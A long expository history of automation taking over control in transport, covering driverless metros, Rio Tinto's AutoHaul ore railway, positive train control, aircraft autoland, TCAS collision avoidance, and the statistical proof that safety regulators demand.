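Historians usually date the first unattended metros to 1981, when lines opened in Kobe and Osaka. *History of New Urban Transit System in Japan* (Matsumoto and Tsunashima, 2024) calls these lines the world's first practical use of unmanned automatic train operation. But driverless systems already ran at airports, and small driverless cars had carried the public in Morgantown, West Virginia, since 1975, so whether Japan came first depends on how large a system must be to count as urban transit.

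The date also has a problem, because both lines opened with staff aboard. Kobe's Port Liner opened on 5 February 1981 and became fully unattended on 1 August 1982, according to Japan Trains Live's *Port Island Line*. Osaka's New Tram opened on 16 March 1981, but Japan Trains Live gives 20 October 1991 as the start of unattended running there. The lines opened within six weeks of each other, in the same country and with similar technology, yet Kobe kept staff aboard for 18 months and Osaka for more than ten and a half years. Engineers had designed Osaka's trains to run without staff, so the difference probably had more to do with the operator's choices than with what the trains could do.

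Both lines addressed the ministry's 1935 objection. *Realisation of unmanned operation of urban public transportation system*, from Japan's Institute of Electrical Engineers, describes control centres that could manage the trains, watch for faults and respond to problems remotely. Kobe's line ran on an elevated track and had full-height doors along every platform, so people could not easily get in front of a train. In its first weeks, the trains often stopped by themselves or failed to depart, which drew public criticism but left passengers safe.

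France followed with the VAL system in Lille. During construction, the US Department of Transportation described it as a 12.7 km line with 17 stations, due to open fully in December 1983. According to City Monitor, it has run at the highest grade of automation since that year.

Accidents can still happen on closed track. On 1 June 2019 an unattended train on Yokohama's Seaside Line left its terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at 25 km/h, injuring 17 passengers. Papers for a Japanese transport ministry panel, MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019), trace the accident to a broken wire. Onboard and trackside equipment had correctly exchanged the new direction, but the command never reached the motor controllers. A driver would probably have noticed at once that the train was moving the wrong way.

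### How far unattended metros have spread

The longest consistent count of GoA4 lines comes from UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Their total length rose from 205 km in 2000 to 2,279 km in 2023, or about 11 per cent a year. The share of lines, cities and carriages grew as well:

| Share of the world's metros that is GoA4 | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Network length | 6% | 11% |
| Lines | 9% | 14% |
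| Carriages | 4% | 9% |
| Cities with at least one GoA4 line | 21% | 30% |

The figure for cities is the highest because a city counts even if it has only one short unattended line. Unattended lines still made up far less than half of total metro length 41 years after Kobe removed its attendants.

Old lines that are hard to convert explain part of this, but cities also kept building new lines that needed drivers. The world's metro network grew by about 9,500 km between 2013 and 2023, while the unattended part grew by roughly 1,600 km, equal to about a sixth of that increase. The unattended total in 2023 also fell short of the roughly 3,000 km that UITP's 2018 report had expected.

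Growth has nevertheless sped up. The first 500 km took 29 years and the next 500 km took eight, according to Railway Technology. UITP's figures show a 75 per cent increase between 2020 and 2023, with most of the openings in Asia. Six driverless lines began running in Riyadh after the 2023 count. Gulf News' *List* (2025) puts their length at 176 km, which would add almost 8 per cent to the 2023 total.

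Other counts give different totals because they define a metro differently. Rollingstock World, citing a study by UITP itself and the consultancy Roland Berger, reports 1,686 km of GoA4 line in 2023. That study classed only 56 per cent of the length as heavy metro and put GoA4 at 9 per cent of all metro routes. UITP's larger count includes monorails, light rail vehicles and magnetic levitation trains if they run on their own right of way, have at least two cars and can hold 100 passengers.

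A more serious difficulty in dating a handover is that UITP's 2018 report defined GoA4 lines as those designed to run without staff aboard. Osaka's line would have qualified throughout the ten years when it carried staff. UITP's series, like the counts of refinery computers, measures what operators have installed, and some of its lines may still have attendants.

### AutoHaul

Rio Tinto's ore railway in the Pilbara region of Western Australia was the first long-distance heavy freight railway to run trains unattended. It has about 1,700 km of track and trains around 2.4 km long. Jackson published a history of the project, AutoHaul, in *Railway Gazette International* in 2019, based on an interview with Shaun Robertson, a rail adviser at the company.

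Rio Tinto had considered automation since the 1990s. It did initial studies in 2006-07, then ran a trial on one of its lines, but paused the project in 2009-10 when the market fell. It completed a full feasibility study in 2011 and began consulting its rail staff and their unions. In 2013-14 it fitted electronically controlled brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons while the railway was running at full capacity. It began installing radio signalling in 2014 and had it ready by 2016. During 2017 trains drove themselves with drivers aboard to supervise.

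The regulator gave its approval in May 2018. Rio Tinto (2018) announced that on 10 July a train with three locomotives had carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore over 280 km to the coast with nobody aboard. Operators monitored it from Perth, more than 1,500 km away. The Western Australian Government's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* dates full deployment of the software to December 2018. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trains ran unattended. The company did not convert the other six because their rolling stock was near the end of its life.

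Development therefore took about eleven years, from the first studies to attended running in 2017. Attended running lasted between six and eighteen months, depending on when in 2017 it began. The last stage, from the first unattended train to 90 per cent of trains running unattended, took seven months. A single company owned the mines, the track and the trains, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to convert.

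The equipment on each locomotive has four operating modes, which cover nearly every stage a handover can pass through:

| Mode | Who drives | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Driver, under the new signalling and protection | Manual control |
| Driver Assist | Driver, with prompts on how to run efficiently | Advisory mode |
| ATO-Attended | Machine, with a driver aboard who can intervene | Supervised operation |
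| Autonomous | Machine, with nobody aboard | Unattended operation |

The prompts in Driver Assist come from a program called the Driving Strategy Engine, which grew out of an earlier system for advising drivers. In automatic running, the locomotive's controller follows instructions from the same program. Rio Tinto could therefore move from advice to control without replacing the software that decided how to drive. The main benefit of automatic driving was consistency. On one section that took about 25 minutes, drivers' times varied by five minutes either way, while automatic times varied by 30 seconds.

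Drivers still take trains through the ports and coastal yards, through the loading stations at two mines, and, at three mines, up slopes so steep that the trains need extra locomotives. To start an automatic trip, a driver prepares the train, sets up its data link to the control centre and selects automatic operation, then leaves the cab and turns a switch on the outside. Blue lights on the roof warn people that the train is running automatically.

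The railway also had to replace what drivers did by looking and listening. Busy level crossings received detectors that shorten the distance an approaching train is allowed to travel if something is on the track. If a train hits an object, a sensor alerts the control centre, where a controller watches the video and decides whether the train may continue. Trackside detectors check for overheated axles and equipment dragging along the ground. A train with an overheated axle slows to 40 km/h until its next stopping point, and a train with dragging equipment stops. Rio Tinto stationed teams of former drivers around the network to repair stopped trains or drive them away. The programme cost $940 million for a freight railway in a thinly populated region.

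### Positive train control

Freight and passenger trains in the United States have moved towards automation differently, through positive train control (PTC). PTC tracks a train's position and speed, calculates its stopping distance, and brakes if the driver fails to slow in time. It guards against collisions, excessive speed, wrongly set switches and trains entering a section where people are working. PTC never starts a train or speeds it up, so it is a protection function and the railway remains at GoA1.

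In 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut. After investigating the accident, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in 1970 a form of automatic train control now called positive train control (PTC). The United States did not require it nationally until October 2008, a month after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The law covered main lines with regular passenger services and busy freight lines that carried especially poisonous gases. Congress set a deadline of 2015, then extended it to 2018, with a further two years for railways that had made enough progress. In December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 route miles that required it.

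Comparing those 50 years with London's two would be misleading, because the 50 years began with a recommendation rather than a funded project, and Amtrak had an early version in service on parts of its Northeast Corridor by 2000. The clearest interval is the 12 years from the law to completion, which is how long a whole country took to install the system once it had to.

Even 12 years is a long time to introduce a system that is only allowed to brake. Automatic braking was an old idea, and the London Underground had long used mechanical trainstops to brake any train that passed a red signal. PTC was hard because trains from dozens of companies use each other's tracks, so every locomotive had to work with other companies' equipment. Safety systems also gave American railways few of the savings that Rio Tinto expected from automatic driving.

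### Main-line passenger trains

The British Railways Board told the minister in 1964 that it would follow the Hainault trial with a view to automatic driving on main lines. In 2018, passenger trains began running automatically on the central section of Thameslink, a main-line route through London. Drivers stayed in the cab, an arrangement City Monitor compared to that on several Underground lines. China's high-speed line between Beijing and Zhangjiakou has used automatic driving at up to 350 km/h since it opened in December 2019, also with a driver aboard. As of 2026, no main-line railway is known to run a regular passenger service with no staff aboard.

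Open track is harder partly because trains need longer to stop and the rails are less predictable. Smith's paper gives the rule London Transport used to calculate a safe stopping distance. On level track it amounts to

$$d = 1.3\,\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ is the emergency braking rate, and 1.3 allows a 30 per cent margin. London Transport assumed a braking rate of 12 per cent of gravity in tunnels but only 10 per cent in the open. From 25 mph, the train needed about 69 metres in a tunnel and 83 metres outside. By the same rule, a main-line train at 125 mph would need about 2 km.

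Neither a driver nor a camera can see 2 km ahead round a bend or in fog. Main-line railways therefore rely on signals and fences to keep the track clear, and the driver often can't prevent a collision with something that gets past them. This weakens the case for keeping a driver as a lookout, but a driver can also warn other trains, inspect damage and look after passengers who may be many kilometres from the nearest road. Metros have platform doors and stations close together, while a main-line railway may have level crossings, animals, fallen trees and freight trains on the same track.

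Removing the driver brings less benefit when trains still need one for part of the route. The chairman of Crossrail, the project that became London's Elizabeth line, said there was no technical reason its trains could not run unattended underground. But the trains continue onto ordinary tracks at the ends of the line, where they need drivers. London Reconnections pointed out before the line opened that removing the driver only in the central section would add complexity for little benefit.

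Japan has gone furthest in replacing licensed drivers with attendants. The ministry's 2019 papers list a study by JR Kyushu, a regional railway company, on automating trains using its existing automatic train-stop system, which would avoid installing costly metro signalling on quieter lines. In March 2024 the company began running trains on its Kashii line with an attendant in the cab who does not need a driver's licence. The attendant can make an emergency stop and lead an evacuation, so the line falls between GoA2 and GoA3.

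## How long did aviation take to let machines land and avoid collisions?

A British government unit began working on automatic landing at the end of the Second World War, about 20 years before an airliner carrying passengers first used part of the unit's system. Collision avoidance took longer. American airlines started looking for a way to prevent mid-air collisions in 1956, and their pilots began receiving computer-generated orders to climb or descend in 1990. In 2009 a regulator let an airliner's autopilot carry out those orders. Pilots still supervise both functions. Because an aircraft can't safely stop in mid-air, the automatic equipment has to keep working, or give control back to a person, even when the ground or another aircraft is seconds away.

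### How an aircraft lands itself

The US Army landed a transport plane automatically on 23 August 1937, using five radio beacons around an airfield in Ohio. It did not pursue the idea, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Autolanding*. Britain had a stronger reason to pursue it, because fog thickened by coal smoke could close London's main airport for days. In 1945-46, Britain formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) from two groups of government researchers.

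In *Automatic Blind Landing*, Taylor (1945; the surviving copy also bears the date April 1948) explained that a skilful pilot using the best radio guidance of the time could come down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of touchdown, but then had to see the ground. A pilot landing blind was already just a link between the instruments and the controls, so Taylor thought it logical to let electrical equipment do the job instead.

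That guidance became the Instrument Landing System (ILS), which airports still use. One transmitter sends two overlapping beams along the runway, one aimed slightly left and the other slightly right, each with its own tone. An aircraft that receives both tones at equal strength is lined up with the runway. If the left-hand tone is stronger, the aircraft is too far left and the autopilot steers right. A second pair of beams guides the aircraft's height in the same way, along a slope of about three degrees down to the runway.

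Buildings reflected the beams, which made them unreliable below about 200 feet. BLEU first laid cables beside the runway for the aircraft to follow, but many airports had no room for a mile of cable. Better ILS antennas made the cables unnecessary by the early 1960s. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes how BLEU controlled height in three stages. The autopilot followed the beams down to about 200 feet. It then stopped following the glide slope and held the aircraft's attitude and speed. At 70 feet, it reduced power and began the flare, raising the nose to slow the descent before touchdown.

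For the flare, BLEU used a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. The autopilot kept the height $h$ and its rate of change in a fixed proportion:

$$h + k\,\frac{dh}{dt} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad h = h_0\,e^{-t/k}.$$

In Taylor's account, the best value of $k$ was about 4.5 seconds. An aircraft at 50 feet should then be sinking at 50 ÷ 4.5, or about 11 feet a second. Just under eight seconds later, at 9 feet, it should be sinking at 2 feet a second, which is gentle enough for a touchdown. The curve never reaches the ground, so a practical system has to aim slightly below the runway. Pilots landing by eye followed a similar curve with $k$ at about 1.5 seconds, so they flared much lower and more sharply.

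BLEU demonstrated the whole system on a small transport plane in 1950 and had made more than 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. The Royal Air Force accepted the system for Vulcan bombers in 1961.

### Two channels or three

The military system had a single channel, meaning one chain of sensors, computer and motors. If that channel went wrong near the ground, the system had no other channel to check it against. Decades later, the same weakness let one faulty sensor cause the Boeing 737 MAX to pitch its nose down. Airlines wanted a system that could still land the plane after a channel failed. In 1959 British European Airways (BEA) and the long-haul airline BOAC ordered different solutions.

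BEA's Trident had three channels working in parallel. If one disagreed with the other two, they outvoted it and a switch disconnected it. Suppose each channel has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing. The chance that at least two fail is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times (10^{-4})^2 = 3 \times 10^{-8},$$

or three in 100 million, provided that the failures are independent. A shared power supply could ruin that calculation, so the channels had to have as little in common as possible.

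BOAC's VC10 had two autopilots, each with a second set of circuits to check it. When an autopilot and its checking circuits disagreed, control passed to the other autopilot. Lumsden writes in *Autoland Development for the VC10* that the second autopilot was often slightly out of step with the first, so the jolt of the changeover disconnected it too. The engineers had expected this design to be lighter and cheaper than one with three channels, but there was little difference.

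Both aircraft had nuisance disconnects, in which the autopilot switched itself off although nothing serious was wrong. Engineers eventually fixed the Trident's by allowing a little slack in the switches that compared the channels. The VC10's disconnects never became rare enough for landings in thick fog, and in 1973 British Airways, BOAC's successor, decided to remove the system. It had less to lose than BEA, because VC10s flew mainly to places where fog was uncommon. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service, while the VC10s had made about 3,500 before they stopped.

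### Which landing was first?

Proving that an autopilot could land in zero visibility would have taken longer than airlines were prepared to wait. Regulators therefore approved automatic landing in steps, each with a lower decision height, the height at which the pilot must see the runway or abandon the landing. Ferrier gives the present limits:

| Category | Decision height | Minimum visibility along the runway |
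|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft | 550 m |
| II | 100 to 200 ft | 350 m |
| IIIA | Below 100 ft | 200 m |
| IIIB | Below 50 ft | 50 m |
| IIIC | None | None |

The steps produced several "firsts", which later writers have often confused. Contributors to *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, separate most of them:

| Date | Aircraft | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
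| 29 September 1962 | Caravelle | First automatic landing by a jet airliner, in a test |
| 10 June 1965 | BEA Trident | First automatic flare with passengers |
| 27 February 1967 | Pan American Boeing 727 | First landing with passengers in which the autopilot controlled all three axes |
| 9 January 1969 | Air Inter Caravelle | First automatic landing with passengers in real Category IIIA fog |

The 1965 date is the best documented. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade journal column, reported that 80 passengers had flown into Heathrow on the Trident, a week after the Air Registration Board approved its system for automatic flares. In fair weather, the autopilot controlled the aircraft's pitch while a pilot kept it straight by hand, because the radio beams were not yet accurate enough to steer by all the way down. Smithsonian magazine credits the 1965 Tridents with the first automatic landings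 in commercial service, but no Trident made a fully automatic touchdown with passengers until 16 May 1967, eleven weeks after Pan American's flight.

The 1969 landing was the first in weather too poor for a pilot to land by eye. Visibility at Paris-Orly was 200 metres and the cloud base 20 metres. Seven more Air Inter flights landed automatically in similar conditions that day. A contributor to *Trident Autoland*, another discussion on the same forum, writes that the Caravelle's approval allowed the autopilot to fly only down to 50 feet, after which the pilot flared by hand. The first discussion attributes that restriction to an earlier approval, from 1964. If it still applied in 1969, the landing was only partly automatic, and fully automatic landings in such fog would not have been allowed until the Trident received Category IIIA approval in 1972.

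BLEU's remit covered both military and civil aircraft, so development time is counted from 1945-46. From then, it took 19 or 20 years to reach the first automatic flare with passengers, about 21 to reach the first complete landing and about 23 to reach the Caravelle's landing in fog. Counted from the airline orders of 1959, the same steps took six, eight and ten years. The longer figures include the time spent inventing much of the equipment; by 1959, the system had already made thousands of landings.

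American regulators preferred to keep pilots in control and give them a better picture of the runway. The FAA became convinced that full automation worked after it sent an airliner to BLEU for trials in 1961. But American airlines had less use for it, because the worst visibility in the United States often came with gusty winds that the early systems could not handle, and few American airports had suitable ILS equipment. The Trident, a 1960s design, could land in thicker fog than early models of the Boeing 757, which came out in the 1980s.

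The American preference also proved workable. *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, a 1979 paper by Brown and Gurney that reopened the question, reports that regulators had generally required an automatic system that could keep working after a failure for landings in visibility below 400 metres. In 1989 an Alaska Airlines crew landed a passenger jet by hand in Category III fog, using guidance projected onto a screen in front of the pilot. Airlines could therefore land in fog without automating the landing, if they gave pilots enough information. Many airliners can now land themselves, but crews mostly use the function in poor visibility, remain responsible for monitoring it, and cannot use it in strong crosswinds.

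### How TCAS calculates an order

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Airlines then began their first concerted effort to develop an on-board collision avoidance system, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a study for the US Congress. The early designs protected an aircraft only from others that carried the same equipment. The FAA evaluated three of them between 1971 and 1975 and found them severely limited in crowded airspace.

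A system first demonstrated in 1974 relied instead on transponders, the radios that most aircraft already carried to answer air traffic control radar, but it caused too much radio interference in crowded airspace. The FAA put more effort into the design after a collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978. In June 1981 the agency's head, J. Lynn Helms, announced an improved version, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), saying, "First we're going to crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run."

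*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) explains how TCAS works. TCAS sends a radio signal every second. Transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their altitude, and the delay before each reply gives the distance. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the aircraft are closest. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, have 24 seconds. With 20 to 48 seconds left, depending on altitude, the pilots hear "traffic, traffic" and start looking for the other aircraft. With 15 to 35 seconds left, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb".

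To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS calculates the result of each. It allows the pilot $d = 5$ seconds to react, then assumes a vertical acceleration $a$ of a quarter of gravity until the aircraft reaches a vertical speed $v$ of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. From level flight with $T$ seconds left, the change in height is

$$\Delta h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right).$$

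With 25 seconds left, this moves the aircraft about 460 feet up or down. If the other aircraft is going to pass 100 feet above, a descent leaves 560 feet between them and a climb only 360, so TCAS orders a descent. It then selects the gentlest manoeuvre that gives the required separation. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange data so that one orders a climb and the other a descent. If both pick the same direction, the unit with the lower transponder address keeps its order and the other reverses.

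TCAS gives only vertical guidance because its antennas measure direction too roughly to choose between a left and a right turn. It also has no information about storms, high ground, aircraft without transponders or what the controller has just told the pilot. Kuchar and Drumm cite these gaps as a major reason regulators certified TCAS only to advise pilots.

Congress made TCAS compulsory in December 1987, after another collision the year before, at Cerritos in California. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the original deadline for large airliners was the end of 1991, but Congress later moved it to the end of 1993. Airlines began flying with commercial TCAS units in 1990, so pilots got automated advice on avoiding collisions 34 years after the Grand Canyon collision and nine years after Helms's announcement. Nine years better reflects how long the engineering took, since much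 of the earlier period went into designs that the FAA abandoned.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo jet were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, their TCAS ordered a climb and the DHL crew's TCAS ordered a descent. The DHL pilots followed TCAS and the Russian pilots followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The collision killed all 71 people aboard.

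TCAS can reverse its orders if an encounter gets worse. At Überlingen, only the Russian aircraft's unit could start a reversal, because it had the lower address. Its calculation assumed that the pilots were obeying the order to climb, so it predicted a comfortable miss until the last few seconds. A reversal would probably have worked, since the Russian crew were already descending. Even if the DHL unit had controlled reversals, another rule prevented them between aircraft less than 100 feet apart in height, as these two were throughout.

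European researchers found ten similar cases, including Überlingen, in which one crew flew against its order and TCAS did not reverse its orders in time. From these they estimated that the situation arose more than 50 times a year in European skies and would cause a collision about once every four years. They proposed that TCAS check whether the aircraft was following its order, and that the 100-foot rule be removed.

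According to Airbus, the accident also led the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and national regulators to decide that TCAS takes precedence over the controller. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) reports that airlines now train pilots to follow TCAS regardless of what air traffic control says. For perhaps half a minute, pilots are therefore meant to disregard the controller's instructions about height. The advice is close to compulsory, but TCAS in this form remains in advisory mode because the pilots still have to move the controls and may refuse an order that would endanger the aircraft.

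### Letting the autopilot obey

Pilots often did not follow TCAS orders in the way its designers had assumed. In 2005 and 2006, Kuchar and Drumm's laboratory recorded how pilots around Boston responded to orders to climb. Only 13 per cent of responses were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed. Another 63 per cent were in the right direction but too slow or too weak, and 24 per cent were in the wrong direction. Some of the wrong-direction responses were reasonable, because American controllers often let pilots keep clear of traffic they can see. But manoeuvring against an order can send both aircraft in the same vertical direction, as happened at Überlingen.

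European pilots did better but still made many errors. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* summarises a 2021 study by the air traffic agency Eurocontrol, which found that crews responded correctly to 58.7 per cent of all orders but only 33.7 per cent of orders to climb or descend. Most of the other orders were to level off, which are easier to follow.

Airbus had by then connected TCAS to the autopilot. The European regulator, EASA, approved the connection for the A380 in August 2009, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009). The new mode arms itself when TCAS detects traffic. If TCAS then orders a manoeuvre, the autopilot flies it, keeping the vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS has marked as safe, and afterwards returns towards the original altitude. Pilots can override the autopilot and fly by hand, following guidance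 bars on the display.

This moved the task from advisory mode to supervised closed loop, 28 years after Helms's announcement and 19 years after airlines began flying with TCAS. In a European trial in 2011, automatic response cut the delay to four seconds or less, according to SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011). Each second of delay reduces separation by 25 feet at the standard vertical speed, so a pilot who takes ten seconds instead of four loses about 150 feet.

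IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, accepted automatic responses to collision alerts on conditions. Its *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto ACAS)* asked that pilots also be able to fly the manoeuvre by hand with the same guidance. Airbus found that crews kept the autopilot engaged in 91 per cent of cases over more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s. Airbus sells the function, but the figure comes from recorded flights rather than a survey of pilots.

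The function has spread slowly to older aircraft. Airbus fitted it as standard to new A330s from April 2012 and to new A320s from February 2017. Yet more than ten years after the A380's approval, it was active on only slightly more than 30 per cent of the A320s and A330s in service. Some of the others already had all the necessary equipment, and their airlines only needed to activate the function.

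### Warnings and automatic recoveries near the ground

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into a hillside because they have lost track of where they are in cloud or darkness. The United States began requiring ground proximity warnings on airliners in the mid-1970s. The first systems measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it, so they gave little notice of a steep slope ahead. Newer systems, in use since the 1990s, compare the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain. In both kinds, a recorded voice tells the pilot to pull up, but the pilot has to fly the climb.

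In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with a system that automatically pulls the aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground. Its computer continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a terrain map. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. The Air Force had tested automatic recovery on an experimental F-16 since the 1980s. By the early 2020s it credited the system with saving at least ten aircraft.

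Fighter pilots need automatic recovery more than airline pilots do. They can pass out in a tight turn, when they can't respond to a warning and there is usually nobody else aboard to take over. They also fly low on purpose, so they would soon have switched off a system that interrupted them unnecessarily. The engineers therefore delayed the recovery until after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

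An airliner cannot wait so long. If an aircraft flying at speed $V$ and descending at an angle $\gamma$ pulls up at $n$ times the force of gravity, the height it loses before levelling off is roughly

$$\Delta h = \frac{V^2\,(1-\cos\gamma)}{g\,(n-1)}.$$

An aircraft descending at 20 degrees and 150 metres a second loses about 35 metres of height in a 5 g recovery and about 140 metres in a 2 g recovery. Airliners are not built for 5 g, so an automatic recovery would have to begin much earlier, when the crew might still be about to correct the descent themselves. It would therefore interrupt more crews who did not need it, and their passengers might not be wearing seat belts.

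### Landing without a pilot

Small aircraft often have one pilot, and if that pilot collapses, the passengers may not know how to land. Garmin, which makes cockpit electronics, launched a programme in 2010 to deal with this and won US certification for its Autoland system in May 2020. A passenger can activate the system with a button, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain and remaining fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops the engine.

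Autoland first took over in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engined King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Daleo, in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, reports that the system activated automatically. The pilots were conscious and could have switched it off, but they left it on because of the difficult conditions and watched it land near Denver. They were therefore supervising the system, although it is meant for emergencies when nobody aboard can.

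That was still the only recorded use in a real emergency in October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). By then more than 15 aircraft models offered Autoland, and US and European regulators had approved it for another in September (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). One success gives almost no information about how often the system would fail. Regulators could still accept it on test evidence, partly because the alternative in such an emergency is usually a crash. An airline that wanted to remove a healthy pilot would need a system that performs better than that pilot, which is a much higher standard.

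### What pilots and controllers still do

Airliners still fly with at least two pilots, who taxi the aircraft, decide whether to divert, find ways round storms and deal with faults the designers did not foresee. On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can sleep while two remain at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed leaving one pilot alone in the cockpit during cruise while the other rests, which would mean airlines need fewer pilots.

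In a study that EASA commissioned and published in 2025, researchers concluded that, with present cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this arrangement would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, would have nobody to check decisions, and would have to leave the controls to use the toilet. A resting colleague called back in an emergency might be too groggy to help at once. An automatic emergency landing could save an aircraft whose pilot had collapsed, but it would not catch a conscious pilot's mistake.

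Air traffic control has handed even less control to machines. In 2026, software warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close and suggests an order for arrivals at busy airports, but controllers still decide and issue the instructions that keep airliners apart. The US government began a large modernisation programme in 2025 to replace old radars, radios and communication lines, and it is hiring more controllers to work with the new equipment.

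## How much proof was demanded before a machine took control?

Aviation regulators expect each system failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a new system for that long before it carries passengers, so regulators approved automatic landing and later flight computers based on calculation, design rules, limited testing and experience gained while a pilot could still take over. Process plants could often avoid this problem by letting a fallible computer run the process and demanding strong evidence only for the separate shutdown system.

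### Where the targets came from

Automatic landing brought numerical safety targets into aviation in the early 1960s, according to the Vertical magazine article *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*. The equipment had so many interconnected parts that it was not obviously safe, and the existing design rules seemed too restrictive. Regulators began to set a level of safety and left designers to show by analysis that their systems would reach it. Accounts of the British work usually give the target as no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings.

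The figure of one in a billion also started as a round number. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* (Ladkin, 2024), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the reasoning from a 1982 book by Lloyd and Tye. They allowed all of an aircraft's systems together one catastrophic failure in ten million flight hours. They assumed such a failure might happen in 100 different ways, so they allowed each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. At the total rate, a fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would have one catastrophe in a little over 30 years, which they considered close to "virtually never".

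Fleets have grown since then. Boeing has delivered more than 11,000 of its 737s, and a fleet of 10,000 aircraft failing at the permitted rate would have three catastrophes a year. System failures destroy far fewer airliners than that, so most systems must either fail less often than their targets allow or have fewer than 100 ways to fail catastrophically. Regulators have nevertheless kept the figure. EASA plans to apply it to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

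The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets weaker targets for failures short of catastrophe. A failure that might seriously injure or kill a few people may happen up to once in ten million flight hours, and one that significantly reduces safety margins up to once in 100,000. The FAA generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a catastrophe is improbable enough. With narrow exceptions, it also forbids designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

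IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industrial plants, has four safety integrity levels (SIL). A protection function may fail up to one in ten times it is needed at SIL 1, and up to one in 10,000 times at SIL 4. For equipment that controls something continuously, the limits range from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at SIL 1 to one in 100 million hours at SIL 4.

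Some users asked for much less proof. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because advanced technology also protects the crew from the enemy. It adds that a moderately reliable surgical robot might reduce the risk to patients, since human surgeons make mistakes fairly often.

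### The rule of three

A system with a constant failure rate of $\lambda$ per hour has a probability of $e^{-\lambda n}$ of running for $n$ hours without failing. Suppose a tester runs it for $n$ hours and sees no failures. At 95 per cent confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with this result is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

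Under the rule of three, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours must run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years. For 99 per cent confidence, the total rises to 4.6 billion hours.

The same rule applies to landings. Showing a rate below one accident in ten million landings would take 30 million landings without an accident. The Tridents made about 50,000 automatic landings in service. Even if all of them were perfect, they could only rule out accident rates above about one in 17,000, which is about 600 times the target rate.

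Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, worked out how much failure-free experience each integrity level would need at 95 per cent confidence:

| Level | Protection: highest failure rate | Demands needed | Continuous control: highest failure rate | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 demands | 30 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 (34 years) |
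| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 demands | 300 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Protection functions are also easier to test than controllers, which is another reason to trust them first. A technician can trigger a fuel cut-off 3,000 times in a few weeks, while testing a controller would take 3,400 years of operation. The technician can also return the cut-off to the same starting state after each test, which makes the trials independent, as the calculation requires.

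IEC 61508 applies these numbers to a complete safety function, including its hardware, and sets no such figure for software alone. The standard highly recommends statistical testing when validating software at SIL 4, yet it acknowledges elsewhere that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

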